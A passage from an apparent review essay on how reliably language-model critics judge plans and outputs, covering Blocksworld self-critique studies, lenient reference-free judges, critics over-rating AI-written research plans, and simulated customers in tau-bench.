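The square root of that figure is the highest correlation with the average rating that we can expect from any critic. With r = 0.07, the ceiling is about 0.57 for six or seven raters and 0.85 for 36. For a single person's ratings it is only 0.26. So a correlation of 0.79 is close to the best possible for the average rating, but the same critic would correlate at only about 0.25 with one person's ratings. This assumes that the 0.07 describes single ratings and also holds for the new raters. A city council could use such a critic to predict how residents in general will see a policy, but the critic would be nearly useless for predicting one resident's view.

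With 18 stories, the correlation of 0.79 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.92. A correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are too high. Barnett and colleagues repeated the ratings with two Claude models, which consistently gave lower scores than o3-mini, but the improvement from the original story to the rewritten one did not differ significantly between the models. The choice of model therefore probably matters little for comparing policies, but more for accepting them at a fixed threshold.

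In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues checked their critic, GPT-5, in a way that makes it look better than it was. They had 162 people each work with a chatbot to reproduce an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results. Three human raters scored 54 submissions per task with the same rubrics, without seeing GPT-5's scores.

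| Task | One rater with another | A fourth rater with the average of three (estimated) | GPT-5 with the average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.387 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Message | 0.280 | 0.39 | 0.171 |
| Acronyms | 0.226 | 0.32 | 0.156 |

Morabito and colleagues compare the first and last columns, which average 0.298 and 0.301, and conclude that the critic agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the first column compares single raters with each other, while the last compares the critic with an average of raters, which is less noisy and so easier to match. The middle column estimates how well another person would match that average, using the formula r√3 / √(1 + 2r). GPT-5 matched the average slightly better than another person would on images, but less than half as well on the other two tasks.

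The shortfall isn't certain, since with 54 submissions the interval around 0.171 is about −0.10 to 0.42. The paper attributes the low figures to the subjectivity of the tasks. Subjectivity does lower the ceiling, but by the same reasoning as before, the ceiling is still about 0.73 for messages and 0.68 for acronyms, far above what the critic reached. GPT-5 also gave higher scores than the raters, by 0.33 points on work done with GPT models and 0.15 on work done with Claude models.

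### Approval before the work and success after it

Even a large panel in full agreement may be wrong about how a plan will turn out. Barnett and colleagues say that their critic estimates perceived reductions in harm, not actual ones. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared expert reviewers' scores for research ideas with scores for the finished projects. Some of the ideas were written by researchers and some by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 ideas, within each participant's preferred topics, to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores run from 1 to 10.

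| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The second set of reviewers may have been stricter, but they scored both kinds of idea, so strictness alone would not explain why effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ideas. A critic that exactly reproduced the first reviewers' scores would have had a signed error of zero against those scores, but against the later ones it would have over-rated the AI ideas' effectiveness by nearly two points. It would also have preferred the AI ideas to the human ideas, which ended up ahead, although that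 lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. Ideas' earlier and later scores correlated only weakly on most measures, and the correlation was moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the projects were carried out, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would succeed. One wrote that a proposal would deserve acceptance anywhere if the experiments worked, while admitting that the method might not work. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, high computing requirements and poor generality, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals. The researchers who carried out the projects had changed some experimental details, and in six AI projects they had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Leaving those six out did not change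 the conclusions.

All the ideas concerned prompting techniques, and the model that generated the AI ideas is now old, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other plans or newer planners. But the first reviewers were human experts judging proposals in their own field. If their approval predicted results poorly, training a critic to match such approval more closely won't improve its forecasts.

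### What each reference loses

Averaging the raters' scores is the usual choice, and it works better when raters differ mostly by chance than when they differ on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight factors, using shared instructions and a calibrated rubric. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. Disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, and consistent gaps between raters reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches. One prioritised safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context.

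More psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still combine incompatible views. Jafari and colleagues call such averaged labels "arithmetic compromises". If one expert gives a reply 5 and another gives it 2, a critic that answers 3.5 has no error against the average but is 1.5 points off for both experts. The average can also hide an objection, since a plan rated 5, 5 and 2 passes a threshold of 4 even though one rater may have seen a serious flaw. It takes little effort to keep the separate ratings and report the critic's error against each rater, as Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues and Dautovi and Wu did.

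Experts can instead discuss each disagreement until they settle on one label. This makes sense when the disagreement comes from an oversight, such as when one reviewer missed that a museum closes on Mondays. Discussion is also more likely to work when the criteria are specific. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers worked with clinicians to define criteria for replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Human raters reached substantial agreement on these criteria before the researchers built a consensus dataset from their labels. The paper lists using domain experts as raters among its future plans, so the raters may have agreed partly because they applied the criteria as written and had no clinical philosophy of their own.

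When experts disagree on principle, the label they settle on mostly reflects whose view prevailed, and it may not even be a compromise. In the pull-request study, the settled labels put AI agents 19 points behind human authors, a wider gap than in either rater's own labels. The tool's builder took part in that discussion, which is a good reason to exclude a critic's developers from such discussions.

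A third option is to predict each person's ratings separately. This suits a plan made for one person, such as the traveller with the bad knee, and it treats disagreement as information. But it needs many ratings from the same person, including some repeated ones, because a single set cannot separate stable taste from a passing mood. Demographic categories may be a poor substitute, since Barnett and colleagues found no consistent significant differences by gender, race or age, although individual ratings varied widely. When a plan affects several people, someone still has to decide whose predicted ratings count.

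A person's satisfaction with a plan depends partly on things outside the plan. Morabito and colleagues told some participants that their chatbot was a stronger model than it was, and others that it was a weaker one. These descriptions still affected people's opinions of the chatbot after three tasks, although they made no difference to the quality of the work. Changes in opinion were related to whether the chatbot had met expectations and how confident people had become, but not to GPT-5's scores for the work. Since those scores agreed poorly with human raters on two of the tasks, the study could have missed a real effect of quality. Still, a traveller who believes that a famous agency wrote her itinerary may well like it more, and a critic that reads only the itinerary cannot account for that.

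Where success is measurable, waiting for outcomes avoids having to decide whose opinion to trust. In the research study it wasn't measurable, and the final scores were still reviewers' opinions, though better informed ones. Outcomes are also expensive to obtain. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 per idea before computing and reviewing costs. A single outcome also depends on luck and execution as well as the plan.

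Outcomes also tend to be missing for the plans that a critic rejects. If people carry out only endorsed plans, they will discover over-endorsement when those plans fail, but they won't find out which rejected plans would have worked. Random assignment avoided this problem in the research study, because ideas went ahead regardless of their first scores. Even so, Si and colleagues dropped one idea that was too vague to carry out without inventing the method. To measure under-endorsement from outcomes, someone has to carry out a sample of rejected plans, which is reasonable for a cheap experiment but much harder to justify for a medical treatment or a bridge.

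## Approving plans that cannot work

When the only question is whether a plan is valid, a program can supply the reference judgement, so disagreement between human raters doesn't matter. Researchers have therefore tested plan critics on puzzles with complete rules, usually Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to rearrange stacks. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, or unstack one from another. Each action has preconditions. For example, the hand can only lift a block with nothing on top of it.

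Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, a green block stands beside them, and the goal is to have the blue block on the green one. A critic receives this plan:

1. Pick up the blue block.
2. Stack the blue block on the green block.

The last step matches the goal, but the first step is impossible because the red block is in the way. A valid plan would first unstack the red block and put it down. VAL, a standard validation program, finds such faults by running the plan against a formal description of the rules and tracking every block.

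### GPT-4 as its own critic

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems. A separate call to GPT-4 judged each draft and explained any fault it found. The planner tried again until the critic approved a draft or 15 rounds had passed. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt, 55 with its own critic, and 88 when the plan validator VAL replaced the critic.

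VAL also checked the final plans from the self-critique loops. The critic had accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a true positive rate of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.84. So 41% of the plans it accepted could not work. The loop with VAL also failed on 12 problems, but those failures were visible because VAL had rejected every draft, while the 38 invalid plans that the critic accepted looked like successes.

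Valmeekam and colleagues calculated the 84% from only the last plan of each loop. It excludes the invalid drafts that the critic caught earlier, so it is not the chance that GPT-4 accepts any given invalid plan. At an average of 3.48 drafts per problem, the critic checked about 348 drafts and rejected about 256. If nearly all the rejected drafts were invalid, it accepted 38 of roughly 290 invalid drafts, or 13%. That error rate is still serious in a long loop, because if the critic's mistakes were independent, it would approve at least one of 15 invalid drafts 88% of the time.

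### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 as a critic outside the loop, on five plans for each of 100 Blocksworld problems: a valid plan, one with an impossible action, one with only possible actions that missed the goal, a random plan, and one written by GPT-4. If the critic judged a plan invalid, it had to name the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions, or the goals the plan missed.

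| Kind of plan | Plans | Right verdict | Right verdict and right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100 | 78 | 78 |
| Impossible action | 100 | 70 | 8 |
| Misses the goal | 100 | 98 | 12 |
| Random | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| GPT-4's own, valid | 55 | 53 | 53 |
| GPT-4's own, impossible action | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-4's own, misses the goal | 5 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-4 accepted none of the random plans and 2% of the constructed plans that missed the goal, but 30% of the constructed plans with an impossible action. It accepted 17 (38%) of the 45 invalid plans it had generated itself. A test set with many random plans therefore makes a critic look safer than it will be with plans from a real planner. But the 38% may be too high. GPT-4's own plans were split into 55 valid and 45 invalid, as were the final plans of the 2023 loops, so the critic may already have accepted some of them once.

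The table implies 49 wrong acceptances among 345 invalid plans, or 14%. The paper's main results give 64, or 19%. Neither count is consistent with the paper's reported overall accuracy of 359 correct verdicts out of 500, so the total is uncertain, but both rates are far below 84%.

GPT-4 correctly rejected 296 invalid plans but correctly explained the fault in only 24 of them. For example, it rejected 98 of the plans that failed to reach the goal, but gave that reason for only 12. For the other 86, it apparently cited an impossible action, although every action in those plans was possible. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the critic has checked the plan.

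A wrong explanation also leads the planner to fix something that isn't broken. Stechly and colleagues measured how much accurate explanations help by using VAL to give GPT-4 feedback. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when it was told only that its draft was wrong, and 87% when it was also told the first error. It solved 68% when they gave no feedback, asked for up to 15 plans and kept the first one that VAL accepted. Their conclusion that the content of feedback matters little holds for their other puzzles, but the 27-point gap on 100 Blocksworld problems is too large to be explained by chance.

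They also had the critic reason step by step before giving its verdict. It then wrongly accepted fewer invalid plans, 26 of 345, but wrongly rejected 37 of the 155 valid ones, up from 24. The whole loop solved 53% of problems, down from 55%.

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names, so an action might be called "succumb" instead of "put down". Changing the names makes no difference to a program that applies the rules, but it made a large difference to GPT-4, which accepted 85% of the valid plans in ordinary Blocksworld and only 3 of 103 valid plans in the renamed version. It accepted 2 of 397 invalid plans in the renamed version. Its verdicts evidently depended on how familiar a plan looked as well as on the rules.

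### Gains without an outside checker

Both studies cast doubt on using language models to check their own plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (December 2025) is much more optimistic. It uses a similar loop, in which one model writes a plan, judges it, and tries again for up to ten more rounds. But the planner is given 16 solved examples, and the critic gets the formal rules of the puzzle and a fixed procedure. For every action, the critic must copy out the preconditions, check them against the current state, and write down the state that follows. In the strongest version, the critic also gets eight worked critiques, whose verdicts the researchers had checked with a validator, and takes a majority vote over five separate judgements.

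The main experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. VAL checked the final plans, and the last column shows the same loop's results when a validator judged the plans.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Own critic | Validator as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% (89.3% with voting) | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% (37.8% with voting) | 37.3% |
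| Logistics (deliveries by truck and plane) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid (a robot, rooms and keys) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

On Blocksworld with 3–5 blocks, self-critique also raised GPT-4o's score from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%. It did not help Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, on Blocksworld.

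The prompt accounts for much of the difference from the earlier studies. With the full zero-shot prompt (no worked critiques), Gemini reached 79.5% on a validation set of 1,000 problems with 3–7 blocks. Removing the formal rules lowered this to 74.4%, and also removing the three-part procedure lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt only asked the critic to verify the plan by a chain of thought, Gemini reached 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% for a single attempt. Switching to Gemini, a newer model, did not by itself make the critique prompts from Stechly and colleagues work. In plain English, self-critique with those prompts moved its score from 18.5% to 19.2%. With formal notation and step-by-step reasoning, the score rose from 39.2% to 65.0%.

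Valmeekam and colleagues emphasised the critic's false positives, while the 2025 paper emphasises the share of problems solved, which can rise even if the critic still approves many bad plans. The 2025 paper shows its error counts only in graphs, where false positives are the most common error and false negatives are very rare.

The number of model calls allows a rough estimate of the critic's false positive rate. With the full zero-shot prompt, Gemini needed about 6,100 calls for 1,000 problems, or roughly 3,050 drafts, since each draft takes one call to write and one to judge. About 795 problems ended with a valid plan, leaving about 2,250 invalid drafts. The critic can have approved at most 205 of these, one for each remaining problem, so its false positive rate was no higher than about 9%. The same calculation for the bare chain-of-thought prompt gives between 32% and 38%. The comparable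 estimate for GPT-4 in 2023 was 13%, so the two critics were closer than the figures "84% false positives" and "89% solved" suggest.

The three studies therefore differ more in their conclusions than in their results. In all of them, GPT-4 or Gemini approved invalid Blocksworld plans often enough that planning with self-critique did worse than planning with a validator. The studies disagree about whether self-critique is still worth using, and the 2025 results are good evidence that it is when no validator exists and the prompt forces the critic to simulate the plan.

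Even then, the written reasons are not fully reliable. In one of the paper's examples, the critic correctly rejects a plan at the ninth step, which picks up block b2 while b3 is on top of it. But the critic also marks b2 as not on the table, although the plan put it there five steps earlier.

It is also unclear how far the method carries over to ordinary plans. A Blocksworld critic can write out the state after each action because the prompt lists everything an action can change. A critic of a train trip has no such list, and a careful simulation with an invented departure time still gives the wrong verdict. The 2025 paper also used model versions from October 2024, and current models probably make fewer mistakes on puzzles this small.

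### When the critic does not know the answer

One proposed cause of over-endorsement is that critics accept any plausible-looking answer when they can't produce the right one themselves. The best evidence concerns answers to questions rather than plans. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 maths and reasoning questions. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as right or wrong. Five of those models then judged the answers with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one.

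The experts also marked each judge's own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge could answer from those it couldn't. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) when it marked one answer at a time.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human reference |
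|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges were close to useless on questions they could not answer themselves. When they were given a reference, agreement on the same questions recovered to between 0.56 and 0.81 (last column). This suggests that only some of the drop could be an artefact of hard questions attracting more wrong answers, which tends to lower kappa because one verdict dominates. When the reference was the judge's own answer, kappa on the questions it could not answer stayed between 0.02 and 0.23.

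In experiments in three languages, Kranti and Vajjala (2026, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*) found that LLM judges tended to give wrong answers credit when they had no reference answer. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though the effect was typically smaller. A comparison with a sample of human ratings showed that the changes were generally for the better. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found the same bias in LLM judges of feedback on students' programs, which were good at recognising correct work but poor at spotting incorrect work.

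Giving a critic the reference answer reduces over-endorsement but does not eliminate it. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, graded 4,530 numerical answers about solar-cell materials against an answer key. It accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of the right ones. Because only 20.4% of the answers were right, these errors raised the apparent success rate to 32.5%, and about four in ten of the answers it accepted were wrong.

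*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns the proposed cause into a model. A judge without a reference has to solve the problem itself and compare its own answer with the candidate's. Suppose a question has k possible answers, and the judge finds the right one with probability c and otherwise picks one of the wrong ones at random. In the simplest case it accepts a candidate only if the two answers match, and then

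TPR = c and FPR = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

The difference between the true and false positive rates is (kc − 1)/(k − 1), which falls to zero when the judge is only guessing (c = 1/k). This fits the collapse that Krumdick and colleagues observed, but it does not explain leniency. With many possible answers, the false positive rate is close to zero, and a judge that worked this way would mostly reject right answers.

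Something else must bias the judge towards approval, probably the candidate answer itself. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that once a judge has seen an answer, the verdict may not depend on whether the answer is correct. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) finds that judges' ratings of single responses cluster near the top of the scale and suggests that most responses seem strong in isolation.

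The block puzzles fit this account fairly well. GPT-4 solved 40% of ordinary Blocksworld problems in one attempt but only 4% of the renamed ones, and as a critic it could barely tell valid from invalid plans in the renamed version. However, it rejected almost all the renamed plans, perhaps because a list of actions with names like "succumb" does not look like a sensible plan. So a critic that cannot solve a problem seems to lose the ability to tell valid plans from invalid ones, and whether it then approves invalid plans or rejects valid ones seems to depend on how sensible the plans look. A direct test would compare a critic's verdicts on planning problems it can solve with its verdicts on those it cannot, as Krumdick and colleagues did for questions.

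### What could serve as the reference for a plan

A critic can be given a reference plan, just as a judge can be given a reference answer, but most requests have many acceptable plans. If the reference itinerary goes to Lyon first and the candidate goes to Dijon first, the critic may treat the difference as a fault. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it gives one of many. The evidence for harm is thin. On 310 summaries, a reference made the judge flag more correct sentences as wrong, but the increase was not significant under one way of scoring (p = 0.133) and only just significant under the other (p = 0.047). The concern is still reasonable for plans, which can differ from each other more than two summaries of the same text do.

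The same paper suggests a better option, which is to give the judge relevant background knowledge. On 500 pairs, a judge with neither this knowledge nor a reference answer had a balanced accuracy of 0.645. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.852 with the knowledge and to 0.919 with the reference answer. The knowledge alone therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement seen with the reference, and part of the remaining gap arises because the correct answers in that test repeat the reference.

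For a plan, the equivalent knowledge is the set of facts and rules that any acceptable plan must respect:

- For the train trip, this means the timetable, fares, opening hours and budget. A critic with the timetable can look up the 6:40 train instead of guessing whether it exists, and it has no reason to prefer one order of cities to another.
- For an agent that uses software, it means a description of each tool, including what the tool needs before it can run and what it changes. This is close to the formal rules in the self-critique prompt.
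- A list of conditions that must hold at the end helps with plans whose steps all work but which miss the goal.

A program can also calculate part of the reference. It might add up the cost, compare arrival and departure times, or track the state after each step, and give the results to the critic. If a program can check every rule, as VAL can in Blocksworld, a language model isn't needed to judge validity. For most plans, programs can check only some of the rules. Stechly and colleagues suggest using a set of partial checkers for these plans, each responsible for the criteria it can test. After an agent carries out a plan on a computer, a verifier can inspect the result instead of the plan.

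Results from Krumdick and colleagues suggest that having the critic write its own plan first and use it as the reference would fail on exactly the requests where the critic needs help.

A reference also has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with one that contained a deliberate error. The faulty references mainly made judges reject correct answers. References can also contain unintended errors. When Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions, they found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning. A travel critic that used last year's timetable as its reference would reject plans that use new trains and approve plans that depend on trains that no longer run.

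## Over-rating quality and other people's satisfaction

No program can check whether a research plan is promising or whether residents would be happy with a new neighbourhood, so the reference judgement has to come from people. LLM critics often give higher scores than those people do. In the clearest experiment on plans, the size of the error depended on who had written the plan.

### Physics plans written by people and by models

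Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, collected plans for eight research projects, on subjects from radio galaxies to laser fabrication. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic wrote a one-page plan without AI, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers and two critics, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 on the same rubric, without knowing who had written them. The last column below averages the two critics' signed errors.

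| Plans written by | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 | +1.40 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 | +0.73 |
| All three models | 3.51 | 4.47 | 4.41 | +0.93 |
| People | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 | +0.01 |

The physicists who reviewed the plans gave both groups similar scores, while the critics scored the AI-written plans about a point higher than the human-written ones. Almost all of this gap arose because the critics scored the AI-written plans higher than the physicists did, rather than scoring the human-written plans lower. This interpretation assumes that a 4 from a critic represents the same quality as a 4 from a physicist, which is reasonable because the rubric describes every level.

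A developer who tested either critic only on human-written plans would therefore find almost no bias, but the critic would then score AI-written plans nearly a point too high. With a threshold of 4, both critics would pass the average AI-written plan, but the human reviewers would fail it.

Subtracting a point from every AI-written plan would not fully correct the scores either, because the critics' error was about twice as large on ChatGPT's plans as on the others. The human reviewers ranked ChatGPT's plans last, while both critics ranked them first. A bias toward plans from the critic's own vendor does not explain this, since Claude Opus 4.8 also scored ChatGPT's plans above Claude's.

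The over-rating also varied between the four aspects in the rubric:

| Aspect | AI plans, human reviewers | AI plans, critics | Signed error, AI plans | Signed error, human plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 3.77 | 4.92 | +1.15 | +0.06 |
| Choice of methods | 3.46 | 4.61 | +1.15 | +0.22 |
| Resources and tools | 3.55 | 4.36 | +0.81 | −0.19 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | 3.24 | 3.88 | +0.64 | −0.06 |

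Compared with the human reviewers, the critics over-rated the AI plans as much on methods as on clarity. Liu and colleagues describe the bias as weakest for the choice of methods because the critics gave AI and human plans fairly similar scores on it, but the critics had also slightly over-rated the human plans' methods. Over-rating methods is the more worrying error, since an unsuitable method is harder to fix than an untidy outline.

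### How far to trust the one-point gap

The critics rated the AI plans above the human plans in all eight projects, which would happen less than 1% of the time if they had no preference. The human reviewers did so in only three. The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on eight human plans of very uneven quality, one of which the human reviewers gave only 2.4.

Liu and colleagues also report that the gap was largest where the human plan was weak, with a correlation of about −0.95. Much of that correlation arises because the gap is the AI score minus the human score, so a low human score produces a large gap even if the two scores are unrelated.

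The human reference scores are a more serious problem. The four reviewers also co-wrote the paper, were not always specialists in the topic, and often disagreed. They guessed the origin of each plan before scoring it, and they recognised 79% of the AI-written plans. If they gave lower scores to plans they suspected were AI-written, some of the critics' apparent over-rating is really under-rating by the reviewers. Liu and colleagues checked for this effect in the critics by having one model score all the plans before guessing their origin, and the gap stayed at about a point (4.51 against 3.50). They report no such check for the human reviewers.

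The human scores could also be too generous. Nobody carried out these plans, and when Si and colleagues had researchers carry out AI-written ideas, the ideas scored well below what expert reviewers had first given them. The plans are also short, with under 300 words of method each, and come from assistants available in mid-2025. The extra detail in a full grant proposal might narrow the gap by giving a critic more to check, or it might only add fluent text that the critic approves of.

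### The same preference in reviews and stories

Critics have favoured machine-written text in other kinds of work too. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. Elo scores are based on head-to-head comparisons, and a 400-point gap usually means odds of ten to one, so this judge would practically never choose a human draft over one of GPT-5.2's. The paper describes the judge as penalising human writing, but Elo scores are relative, so they cannot show whether it marked the human drafts down or GPT-5.2's up.

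The same judge did moderately well at assessing whether a draft covered the expected papers (a rank correlation of 0.55 with experts). It did poorly at assessing whether the claims were supported and whether the suggestions for further research were good. Plan critics may have a similar problem, since it is easier to confirm that a budget section exists than that the budget is realistic.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a language model gave every AI-written short story a perfect score on originality, value, overall creativity and several other measures when no label showed the story's source. Human ratings of the same stories differed significantly. A critic that gives every candidate full marks also can't be used to choose between them, whatever the threshold.

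### Novelty that experts did not see

Originality is especially hard to score because a critic has to know what others have already tried. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) studied research questions, which come a step before a plan. It reconstructed the questions that 746 recent computer-science papers set out to answer. Six models then read the earlier work behind each paper and wrote five questions of their own.

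Two critics, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3. The best of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 2.08 for non-obviousness, compared with 1.55 for the reference question from the paper. Two experts then made blind comparisons for 50 cases, using the same rubric.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Reference question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
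| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The critics' figures in this table overstate their preference for GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 had five chances to beat a single reference question. If all six questions were equally good and a critic scored them at random, without ties, one of GPT-5.5's five would score highest 83% of the time, which is close to Gemini's 82%. Ties would lower that figure, so the critics may still have some real preference, but the win rate alone can't establish it.

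The experts' verdicts are more informative. Expert 1 strongly preferred the reference questions, and Expert 2 leaned the same way, though a 28 to 19 split is compatible with no preference. If the critics' scores tracked non-obviousness, taking the best of five should have given GPT-5.5 an advantage with the experts too.

Agreement on individual questions was low. The two experts gave the same verdict 60% of the time, but both often chose the reference, so much of that agreement could be due to chance, and kappa was only about 0.21. Between an expert and a critic, kappa was between about 0.03 and 0.06, so the critics' verdicts contained almost no information about which questions an expert would find less obvious.

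According to the experts, many of GPT-5.5's questions copied the form of a research gap but were narrow and stayed too close to the papers the model had read. A measure of semantic similarity did not detect this, and it rated the reference questions as slightly closer to the earlier papers than GPT-5.5's were. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked critics directly about narrowness, their answers agreed more with the experts. The critics could apparently recognise the fault to some extent, but did not count it when the rubric covered only novelty.

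The reference questions came from published and well-cited papers, so they set a high standard. An expert might also have recognised some of them.

### Rating a conversation someone else had

A person's satisfaction is even harder to judge from outside. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared critics' judgments with those of people who had just used a customer-service agent. Both judged completed conversations rather than plans. The 165 tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. A language model normally plays the customer, but here 451 people did, then filled in a survey. GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations.

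| Survey question | Answer options | GPT-5.1 minus people | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 | 55% |
| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 | 21% |
| Overall performance | 5 | about +0.7 | 18% |
| Did it complete the task? | 5 | −0.15 | −4% |

The first two errors are similar in points, but the question about human-likeness has only three answers (no, partially and yes). With a gap of 1.11, people's average answer must have been below "partially", even if GPT-5.1 said yes every time. GPT-5.1 was much too generous about what the agent had been like to deal with, but nearly right about whether it had completed the task, which a reader can mostly work out from the transcript.

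The true gap may be even larger. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove poor-quality conversations and instructed it to check, among other things, whether the survey answers reflected what had happened. This may have removed some people whose opinions differed most from a language model's. But the participants were playing a role and had no real flight or refund at stake, so their irritation may not match a real customer's.

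Zhou and colleagues also had 31 language models play the customer. They tended to give all the details at once, to stay polite, and to cooperate when the agent made mistakes. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but in up to 77.8% with the simulated customers. If the same model plays the customer and then rates the agent, its satisfaction score can be too high, because the conversation goes better than it would with a person and the model rates it more generously than a person would.

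An automatic check of the outcome did not match people's opinions either. τ-bench gives a point if the company's database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these people may have been wrong about the outcome, since a customer can't see the database, but the question here is whether they were satisfied.

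### An attempt to prompt the problem away

One apparent remedy is to describe real customers to the model and ask it to behave like them. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. In a new prompt, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after mistakes.

| Behaviour of the simulated customer | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
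|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

Politeness and the timing of information moved closer to the human figures. But the model became too uncertain, and it showed less emotion although it was prompted to show more. Its overall similarity to people, on an index from 0 to 100, fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, averaged over groups of easier and harder tasks, grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

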